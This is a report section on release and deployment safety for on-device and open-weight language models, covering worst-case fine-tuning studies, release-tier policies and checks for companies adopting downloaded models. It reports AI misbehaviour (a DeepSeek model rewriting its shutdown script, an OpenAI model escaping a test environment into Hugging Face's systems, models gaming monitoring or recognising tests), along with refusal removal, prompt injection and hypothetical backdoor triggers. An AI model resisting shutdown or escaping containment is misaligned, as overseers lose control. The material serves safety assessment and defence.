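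This matters more for Apple's most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, than for the ones on the phone. Apple built it for complex reasoning and for carrying out tasks with other software, and Subramanya compared its quality to that of Google's best Gemini models. The model runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud. To keep Google from reading the requests, Apple uses hardware designed to hide data from the machine's owner. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that the system also regularly restarts the shared software that runs the model and keeps its encryption keys on a separate virtual machine.

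Apple says independent researchers can verify that the system never stores or exposes users' data. This is valuable because users of most cloud services have to trust the operator. But these checks test only privacy. Finding out whether the model gives dangerous answers requires testing the model itself.

An app can also switch between arrangements during a conversation. In Apple's demonstration, a craft app analyses photographs with the built-in model, then switches to Private Cloud Compute to suggest projects, carrying over the earlier conversation. The same framework lets an app use Claude or Gemini on their developers' servers. If the craft app switched to either, the other developer's filters and logging rules would apply to what it sent, instead of Apple's privacy guarantee. A business that approves an app because it "runs on the device" should ask which requests leave the device and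 where they go.

### Gemini Nano and small open models

Gemini Nano, Google's equivalent of Apple's built-in model, runs on Android phones. Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* describes AFM Core as somewhat similar to Nano. Android runs Nano through a system service called AICore, which also keeps the model up to date. Apps send requests to AICore, so app makers don't need to supply their own weights.

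Apple makes the iPhone, its operating system and the version of the model that runs on it. On a Samsung or Motorola phone, Google develops the model and another company makes the device. A business choosing Android phones therefore needs to know which company can send a corrected model to the particular handset, and for how many years. Google's promise of a corrected model is less useful if the phone no longer receives the software that model needs.

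Llama 3.2 is different, even on the same phone, because an app maker that includes it can keep one version for as long as it likes. This makes testing simpler than with Apple's changing model. A clinic's translation app, for example, would behave the same way after a system update. But if someone discovered a fault in that version of Llama, the clinic would depend on the app maker to notice and send out a fix.

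The user can also alter an open model, possibly on the same device. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) examines sustained training of a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone. A model's refusals are no more durable on a phone than anywhere else, so whoever installs Llama 3.2 can train them away. No system filter will then screen the altered model's output.

### How much protection comes from limited ability

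For the most serious misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, the best protection on a phone today is probably that the model isn't good enough. Simon reports that Apple's guide for app makers advises against using the built-in model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. Simon also tested Core Advanced on maths problems against three open models running on the same Mac, and it came last. Someone looking for expert help would therefore have little reason to try to get around Apple's filters when they could download a better model for free.

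An attacker gains less by removing refusals from a small model, as the Llama tests by Dombrowski and colleagues showed. The model's limited ability also has an advantage over other safeguards, because no one has to operate it and it still works when the device is offline.

A small model's limited capability offers little protection against misuse that requires no expertise. Many phones can now run models larger and better than GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld for fear that it would be used to produce deceptive text. A small model can write a convincing message from a fake bank, and a fraudster who runs it at home has no account that a provider could close.

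A weak model can also do damage through the data and apps it can access. Siri can draw on a user's personal content, see what is on the screen and take actions inside apps. A model with this access might send a private photograph to the wrong person because it misread a message or followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. Poor reasoning increases this risk, and the useful safeguards are limits on what the model may do without asking the user.

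The limits on what on-device models can do are also loosening. Friese (2026), in *Apple Foundation Models*, attributes these limits to a mobile device's memory, processing power and heat, and notes that most on-device models don't do extended reasoning. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the largest model a flagship phone can run in 2026 at roughly 4 billion weights, which take up about 2 GB at four bits each.

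Apple gets around the memory limit in Core Advanced by keeping the model's 20 billion weights in the device's flash storage, which is larger and cheaper than working memory, and loading only the parts each request is likely to need. Shortly after a long request, Simon measured 2.0 GiB of memory in use, including the safety models. An open model of similar size, run in the usual way, used about 15 GiB. If developers of open models adopt the same design, people could run much larger models on devices they already own, without Apple's filters.

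Models also improve without getting larger. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion-weight AFM 3 Core to its predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Giving a model more time to work can also help. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a result in which the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 outperformed an 8-billion-weight model by searching through many possible answers.

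The argument that models on personal devices are too limited to do much harm is already weak for larger computers. In October 2026, MacRumors listed a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory at $22,299. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 200 GB at four bits per weight, so that machine could hold a model larger than most companies have ever trained. A criminal group could afford the machine, though it costs too much for casual misuse.

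It is uncertain how long models that run on phones will lag behind, and the number of weights is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer that cites limited ability as a reason for releasing a model should measure that ability directly, by removing the refusals from a test copy and giving it the tools and time an attacker would have. The developer needs to repeat the test for each new model, because no other safeguard in an open on-device release will prevent misuse once a model is capable of it.

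## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Because a developer can't recall published weights, it has to do most of its safety work before releasing them, in roughly this order:

1. Test the model without its external safeguards.
2. Estimate what a capable party could make of it by training it further.
3. Compare the result with models that people can already get.
4. Choose full release, staged release or no release.
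5. Prepare for problems that appear once the weights are out.

### Testing what people will download

Results from a developer's own service may depend on filters that a downloader won't have. In a test Concordia AI published in November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights needs the rate measured without guardrails.

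DeepSeek's release policy, which the company summarised in a 12-page document on 3 December 2026, takes account of this difference. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, that DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a particular release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek can count its filters among those safeguards for its website and API but not for published weights, so it tests the model again with the filters off and approves the two kinds of release separately.

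### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Someone who downloads a model can turn off its filters and also train it to stop refusing. Developers of open models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, their team at the company tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. This was the first detailed public example of such a test.

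OpenAI judges dangerous abilities against a threshold it calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The team tested biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks, because the model was not close to the threshold.

The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train a finished model further but could not build one this good from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse close to zero unsafe requests while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in each area.

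| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison models** | OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that doesn't refuse; the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
| **Effect of further training** | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level hacking exercises, within the margin of error |
| **Result against o3** | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about level on average in four tests run with SecureBio | No better on any test |
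| **Result against open models** | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 in the SecureBio tests | Not tested |
| **Where the model still fell short** | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where experts did better | Long tasks; neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and using web search, so an attacker could get much of the benefit without spending the whole assumed budget. In cybersecurity, the model never refused the test tasks. It failed mostly because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on more hacking exercises did little to fix them. The team estimated that solving 75% of the professional exercises would take 367 attempts per exercise. That many attempts may be practical for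 a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do.

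### How reviewers could dispute the result

Much depends on the comparison with o3, which makes it hard to judge how far a model is from the High threshold. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and noted that o3 was itself close to that threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. A model that scores somewhat below o3 on OpenAI's tests and level with it on SecureBio's could be well under the threshold or only just under it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain its reasoning.

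An attacker could also be stronger than the one in the study. METR points out that the study would not cover a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss heavily for its own work and then published the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting tools simple, and that restoring the dangerous material filtered out of pretraining might have helped the model more. Attackers' tools keep improving after a release, so a ceiling measured in August 2025 may be too low for the same weights a year later.

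The comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. The team didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models more convincing than the claim that it stayed below the High threshold.

METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI limited it to changes the company could make within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones, and considered the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for High, only partly met. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its published account. METR removed one reference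 to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and says that its conclusions didn't change.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the fine-tuning service Tinker, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company planned to test a lighter version, Inkling-Small, before publishing that model's weights. The company had released both models' weights by the end of the month.

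According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the two models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, might make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that is cheaper or simpler to run can help more people do harm even if it scores no higher than its rivals.

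Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including by AI agents with access to tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company reports that the results of all three were in line with those of other open models.

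Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. How far their results apply to a retrained copy depends on what they tested.

| Tester | What it looked for | Relevance to a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour | Low, because training can change the behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide | Low, for the same reason |
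| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High, though further training could add to these abilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested | Low, because training can change these tendencies |

The behavioural tests still matter, because many people will use the model as released. But the case for publishing the weights depends more on FAR.AI's work and on Thinking Machines' own fine-tuning study, in which the company tried to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. From all three kinds of test, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

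OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models too, but it also had a fixed threshold that the model was not supposed to reach. A finding that a model adds no material risk does not set a fixed limit, because it depends on how dangerous existing models are.

### DeepSeek's tiers and the three zones

Two sets of rules from 2026 are meant to turn the results of such tests into a decision. DeepSeek's policy sorts each model into one of three tiers. The framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI uses green, yellow and red zones. Both refer to red lines, which mark outcomes too dangerous to accept.

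| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis for the decision** | How the model compares with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from altered copies |
| **Least restrictive** | L1, weaker than the strongest open model: publish after the usual safety assessment | Green: publish in full, with documentation and a way to report problems |
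| **Middle** | L2, at least as strong as the best open model but behind the closed frontier: analyse the red lines, reduce the risks, consider staged release and get approval from an ethics committee | Yellow: release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer an API while evaluation continues |
| **Most restrictive** | L3, level with or ahead of the closed frontier: don't publish unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines | Red, across a red line: suspend the release |

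DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, rather than an overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). This is sensible because a model with mediocre general scores can still lead in one dangerous area.

ChinaTechNews observes that DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit the company to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models. Outsiders may therefore learn that an L3 model had a sufficient margin without being able to check how large it was. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 also doubts whether AI companies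 will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Tse and colleagues set their thresholds by weighing where people will run the model, who could misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Weights that are unacceptable to publish this year can therefore become acceptable later, if hospitals repair their networks or DNA synthesis companies start screening orders. But the framework has no rule for how much one factor can offset another, so two careful reviewers could reach different answers.

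The two documents also differ on loss of control. Tse and colleagues left it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence for including it. Concordia AI's own test of the DeepSeek model is a reason to reconsider, since removing the provider's guardrails more than tripled the rate at which the model interfered with its shutdown. One test doesn't settle the question, but it supports DeepSeek's choice to test for loss of control separately.

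Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This gave it several chances to stop. A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to stop, because publishing the weights at the last stage is as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

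### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose the developer of Heron, the laptop assistant from the earlier example, builds a much larger model called Osprey. The developer removes Osprey's filters and refusals, trains it further as an attacker might, and scores its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. The scores are invented, and real assessments involve many tests and much judgement.

| Risk area | Osprey | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek tier |
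|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 52 | 78 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 44 | 70 | L1 |

DeepSeek's rules would keep Osprey's weights private unless the company could document a safety margin for manipulation and the committee approved the release. This would apply even though Osprey would seem to add nothing new if models were ranked overall, since it averages about 51 and the strongest open model averages 53.5.

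Suppose reviewers decide that Osprey's skill at manipulation is well below the red line, but that its hacking ability could seriously harm organisations that are slow to patch their software. Osprey then goes into the yellow zone, so its developer gives it to security teams first and publishes the weights later if the results are reassuring.

A month later a less cautious developer publishes an open model that scores 70 for both cyberattacks and manipulation. Osprey is now L1 in every area, and DeepSeek's rules let its developer publish it after the usual assessment. But under the zones, Osprey is still yellow because the slow organisations haven't repaired their software. Its developer can now argue, though, that publishing it would make little difference.

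### When each release raises the baseline

That argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm when a stronger one is already free to download. The argument is much weaker as a rule for a whole industry, because each release joins the models that the next one is compared with.

Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is a score of 80, the strongest open model scores 58, and each new release adds 4 points. The sixth release reaches 82. Each of the six developers could truthfully claim that its model was only slightly more capable than what people already had, yet together they crossed the line. In the gpt-oss study, some margins of error were several percentage points wide, so steps of this size could be too small to detect. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

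The upper comparison moves too. Osprey was rated L3 for manipulation because it scored 66 and the leading closed model scored 65. If a closed developer releases a model that scores 75, Osprey falls to L2 even though it hasn't changed. Only the red lines are fixed, so it matters that DeepSeek doesn't have to show how it measures the distance to them.

Developers also use open models to build new models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

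Both sets of rules address this problem. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the overall trend has changed the threshold for release. A simple addition would be to compare every new model with the strongest open model from a fixed date as well as with the latest one. In the example, the sixth release is 4 points above the fifth but 24 above the starting point, and a developer would find it hard to call a 24-point increase negligible.

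### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model's weights delays the spread of its abilities but rarely prevents it. The UK AI Security Institute measured this delay for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

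The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

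Someone who wanted Opus 4.6's skill at short hacking tasks without Anthropic's filters and monitoring therefore had to wait about four months. The open model, GLM-5.2, was also cheaper on tasks that both models always solved, costing $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

These figures measure how long a closed developer can delay open access to a level of ability by withholding its weights while others keep publishing theirs. The delay is shorter for a developer that already competes with other open models. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, and GLM-5.2 came out about two months later. If DeepSeek had kept V4-Pro's weights private, anyone who wanted that level of ability could have used GLM-5.2 instead. The delay would be longer if several developers agreed to withhold their weights.

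A delay of a few months is valuable only if people use it. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, particularly if it has early access to the stronger closed model. Passing a law that requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders would probably take longer, so the same delay may do less to reduce biological risk. AISI's result covers only hacking, so it can't be used to estimate the delay in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data that put the general delay at four to eight months.

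The gap between open and closed models may also widen again. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### The argument over frontier weights

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them lets outside researchers study what happens inside a model and check the developer's claims, which is often impossible through an API. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. A developer could allow much of this work by giving auditors full access to a private model, but the developer would then choose the auditors.

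Open weights also help defenders. A security team can run a model on its own machines and adapt it without sending details of its weaknesses to another company. No one can cut off the team's access, whereas every Fable 5 customer lost access in June 2026. Tse and colleagues cite Nvidia's July announcement of an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to support both this argument and the claim that open weights increase competition.

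The argument about power is the hardest to address with restricted access, because the laboratory that grants access stays in charge. Thinking Machines argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and that without strong open models, only a few laboratories may have the expertise to build and govern AI. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages and professions that large companies neglect.

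However, publishing a model gives it to everyone at once, so a developer can't admit hospital security teams and exclude extortionists. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. Better refusals would have done little to stop a determined attacker, but removing them would at least have taken some effort.

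Mythos Preview illustrates the stakes of publishing a frontier model's weights. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to find the same flaws before attackers do, but attackers could still exploit a flaw on any machine whose owner hadn't yet installed the fix.

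Publishing the weights also makes AI-generated material harder to identify, including faked images and mass-produced propaganda. A developer can add hidden marks to the text or images its service produces, but someone running the published model can usually remove or avoid the marks.

This conflict is minor for most models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models whose dangerous abilities approach the frontier. A clinic that wants to summarise notes on its own computers can usually manage with a model that is six months behind, so a delay does it little harm. Delay harms defenders more, because they may face attackers with better tools. This favours publishing models that are clearly less capable than existing open ones, and giving frontier hacking models to vetted defenders before anyone else. The case for publishing those frontier models later depends on what the defenders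 find and how quickly they can fix it.

Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. But a decision to wait needs a review date, or a temporary restriction can become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it.

### Preparing for what nobody can recall

Once the weights are public, the developer has to find out about misuse indirectly. DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and to take complaints through a published contact. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar models behind an API, which may show what people are attempting with downloaded copies. They also suggest checking altered versions that people post on hosting sites. A hidden fingerprint in the weights can help identify those versions, though a skilled person can often remove it.

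The developer can make the indirect work easier before release. It can publish its test methods and results so that others can repeat the tests on altered copies, and agree with the main hosting sites on how to report a dangerous version. It can also include a filter for businesses that want one. DeepSeek's model cards will state which risks the company assessed and why it decided to publish, so outsiders can challenge specific claims.

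Some discoveries will come too late to change the decision. Suppose new software lets an old open model carry out attacks that it failed to complete in the original tests. The developer should repeat its worst-case test with the new software, warn the organisations most at risk, and share what it knows about recognising the attacks. It should also consider the new result when deciding whether to publish similar models.

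A developer that decides not to publish its weights has to secure them, because a thief could release them anyway. DeepSeek's policy includes protecting its models and the systems that hold them from theft and unauthorised release. Every partner that receives the weights during a staged release needs the same protection, since a leak from any one of them would end the staging.

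## What the party that takes over a model must check and answer for

A company that downloads a model, or installs one from a supplier, takes over powers that the developer used to hold, and some legal duties may come with them. Suppose an insurer downloads Z.AI's GLM-5.2, trains it on old claims files and runs it as an assistant for its staff. Before anyone relies on the assistant, the insurer should:

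1. Establish where the model came from and exactly which version it is.
2. Find out what the developer tested, and in what configuration.
3. List the external safeguards that didn't come with the weights, and replace the ones it needs.
4. Test the model's safety again after fine-tuning, compressing or merging it.
5. Arrange a way to receive corrections.
6. Name a person who can stop the model.

### Origin and exact version

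GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and differ only in post-training, according to Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence about the other.

The same version of a model can also come in several forms. GLM-5.2 is available with 16 or 8 bits per weight, and the 8-bit form needs half the memory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the 8-bit form because Z.ai seems to serve that one to users (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The insurer should record which form it has.

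A model's name may hide its origin. In a joint November report on Chinese open models in American products, the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An insurer that gets its model from a software supplier should ask for the name of the base model and a list of every later change.

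The insurer should also compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. Sites that distribute models can be hacked. TechNode (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for open models. An intruder who can replace a model file may also be able to replace the checksum beside it, so the insurer should get the checksum from the developer's own website. A match shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the model is safe.

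CAISI also reran two of the tests for which Z.AI had published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, and confirmed that it got the same results. Any receiver can do this, and it can reveal a faulty installation before the company builds anything on it. Small differences in setup can change the results. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommends.

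### What the developer tested

Z.AI published scores for coding and other abilities but, according to CAISI, none for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to attacks that take over an AI agent. The insurer therefore has to rely on its own tests and outside ones.

When a developer does publish safety results, the receiver should check the configuration behind them, including how many bits per weight the model used. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it warns that Z.AI's API could give different results, especially in safety tests. CAISI's results are useful to the insurer because their setups are close, but they would be less useful to a company that planned to buy the hosted service.

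Comparisons between models need the same care. In CAISI's safety tests, the American closed models ran with the filters that ordinary customers get. Some of their lead over GLM-5.2 may therefore come from those filters rather than better training.

### What did not come with the weights

Whoever runs GLM-5.2 has to provide access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing, and enforce its own policies, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The insurer could replace the main protections of a closed API as follows.

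| Missing protection | Possible replacement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filters | A published filter model, such as Meta's Llama Guard | It may not recognise harms specific to insurance, such as help with a false claim |
| Account checks | Staff logins with different permissions for different teams | Someone with a stolen password gets the same permissions |
| Usage monitoring | The insurer's own logs, and someone to read them | The insurer sees only its own traffic, so it can't spot an attack spread across many companies |
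| Account bans | A way to suspend one user without stopping the whole service | It works only if someone notices the misuse |

How much of this the insurer needs depends on who will use the assistant. Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from uninformed decisions. With 40 claims handlers, reckless use is the more likely problem. For example, someone might let the assistant reject claims without a person checking them. If the insurer opens the assistant to the public, it needs much stronger protection against deliberate attacks.

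### Testing again after every change

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and the company may not notice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often fail to detect this damage.

Compression can also change a model's behaviour, because it rounds every weight. CAISI used the science and mathematics scores to check that the 8-bit model performed about as well as the original. That was a sensible test of ability, but refusals could weaken while those scores stay the same, so a company that compresses a model should test both ability and refusals.

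A merged model may behave differently from all the models that went into it, so separate tests of the originals don't cover it. The most important test is of the final version, with the filters, instructions and tools that staff will use. If that test fails, the company can test saved copies from the earlier steps to find out which step caused the problem.

The test also has to be large enough. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the share of harmful requests that the assistant fulfils from 1% to 5%. In a test of 30 independent requests, there is still a 21% chance that it fulfils none (0.95³⁰). With 100 requests, the chance falls to 0.6%. The insurer should put the same requests to the model before and after each change, and should include some harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

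### Corrections and the power to stop

Tse and colleagues point out that corrections to an open model work only if downstream parties adopt them. The insurer should therefore assign someone to follow the developer's notices and security reports about the model.

A corrected version of GLM doesn't include the insurer's training on claims, so to adopt it, the insurer has to repeat that fine-tuning and then its safety tests. This is much quicker if it has kept the training data, settings and test requests. A new version can also bring abilities that nobody asked for, as the hacking scores of GLM-5.3 show, so the insurer shouldn't install updates automatically.

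The person who can stop the model needs the technical access to do it and the authority to act without asking the team whose project depends on it. They also need a deputy and a plan for doing the work without the model. Airbnb's AI assistant, which runs on a Chinese open model, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Stopping it would leave an average of about 3,300 interactions an hour for people or another model to handle. If nobody has arranged for a replacement, the person in charge will be reluctant to stop the model. A rehearsal would show whether the plan works.

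### Faults that the receiver can't see

After a handoff, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and the receiver can't see how the developer trained it. The receiver has all the weights, but nobody can tell from them everything the training data contained or all the behaviour it produced.

Products that use the same base model can all inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues list embedded biases, vulnerabilities to attack and an ability to game monitoring among these flaws. A prompt that defeats the insurer's assistant might therefore also defeat a bank's. Buying a second product as a backup won't help much if both suppliers started from the same model.

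Some faults may come from a different developer. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. A model trained to imitate another model's answers could also copy some of its mistakes. The insurer would have no record of this, because the original developer never agreed to supply anything.

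A deliberate backdoor is the hardest fault to find. Suppose someone trained a model to leak data whenever a prompt contains a particular pair of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A tester who tried 100 a second would need about 290 days to try each pair once, and wouldn't know in advance that the trigger was a pair of words, since it might be a date or a whole sentence.

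The insurer can still limit the damage by blocking the assistant's internet access, giving it only the files each task requires, and having a person approve payments. These limits work against faults nobody has found yet. The insurer could also choose a model such as K2-Horizon, whose developer published the training data. The data contains trillions of tokens, too many to read, but anyone could search it for a suspicious phrase once a fault appeared.

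### What outside tests have found

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, and found its safeguards mixed.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | None of 31 public attacks succeeded. It also held out longer against automated attacks than other open models, but not as long as American closed ones | The automated attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it |
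| 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose | It refused most, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks | Attackers can hide their purpose, or spread a request over several messages |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on real software | It never refused | How it would respond under a company's own instructions |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones | CAISI measured how fully the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct |

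GLM-5.2 usually refused when someone stated a criminal purpose, but it did the same kind of work when the request looked like a technical exercise. This may explain why the model refused no offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's own tests. A company that tests only with openly malicious requests could easily overestimate the model's safeguards.

None of CAISI's tests searched for a hidden trigger. CAISI tested all the models with their trained-in refusals intact, so the results show how easy it is to misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. Someone who retrains the model can misuse it further. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which may also distort the results.

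Such results also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones in ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and CAISI soon measured 32% for another open model, Kimi K3. A company can't use an assessment from July to judge how its model compares with those that attackers have in December.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider under the EU's AI Act if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold is indicative, so the Commission can still judge a case on its facts.

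A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. If Heron, the laptop assistant from the earlier example, has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Change to Heron | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above one third? |
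|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insurance claims | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% | No |
| Extended training on legal and medical text | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 6.7% | No |
| Retraining for a new group of languages | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For most models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The second company in the table would then be over the threshold, so it has a reason to ask the developer for the original figure. For a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

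A company over the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, summarise the training data it added and adopt a policy on copyright. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The rule spares ordinary businesses, but it is based on the amount of further training rather than the danger of the resulting model. Training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on 300 million tokens of biology text, which was 0.05% of the original training and roughly 600 times below the threshold. Someone may therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under the rule.

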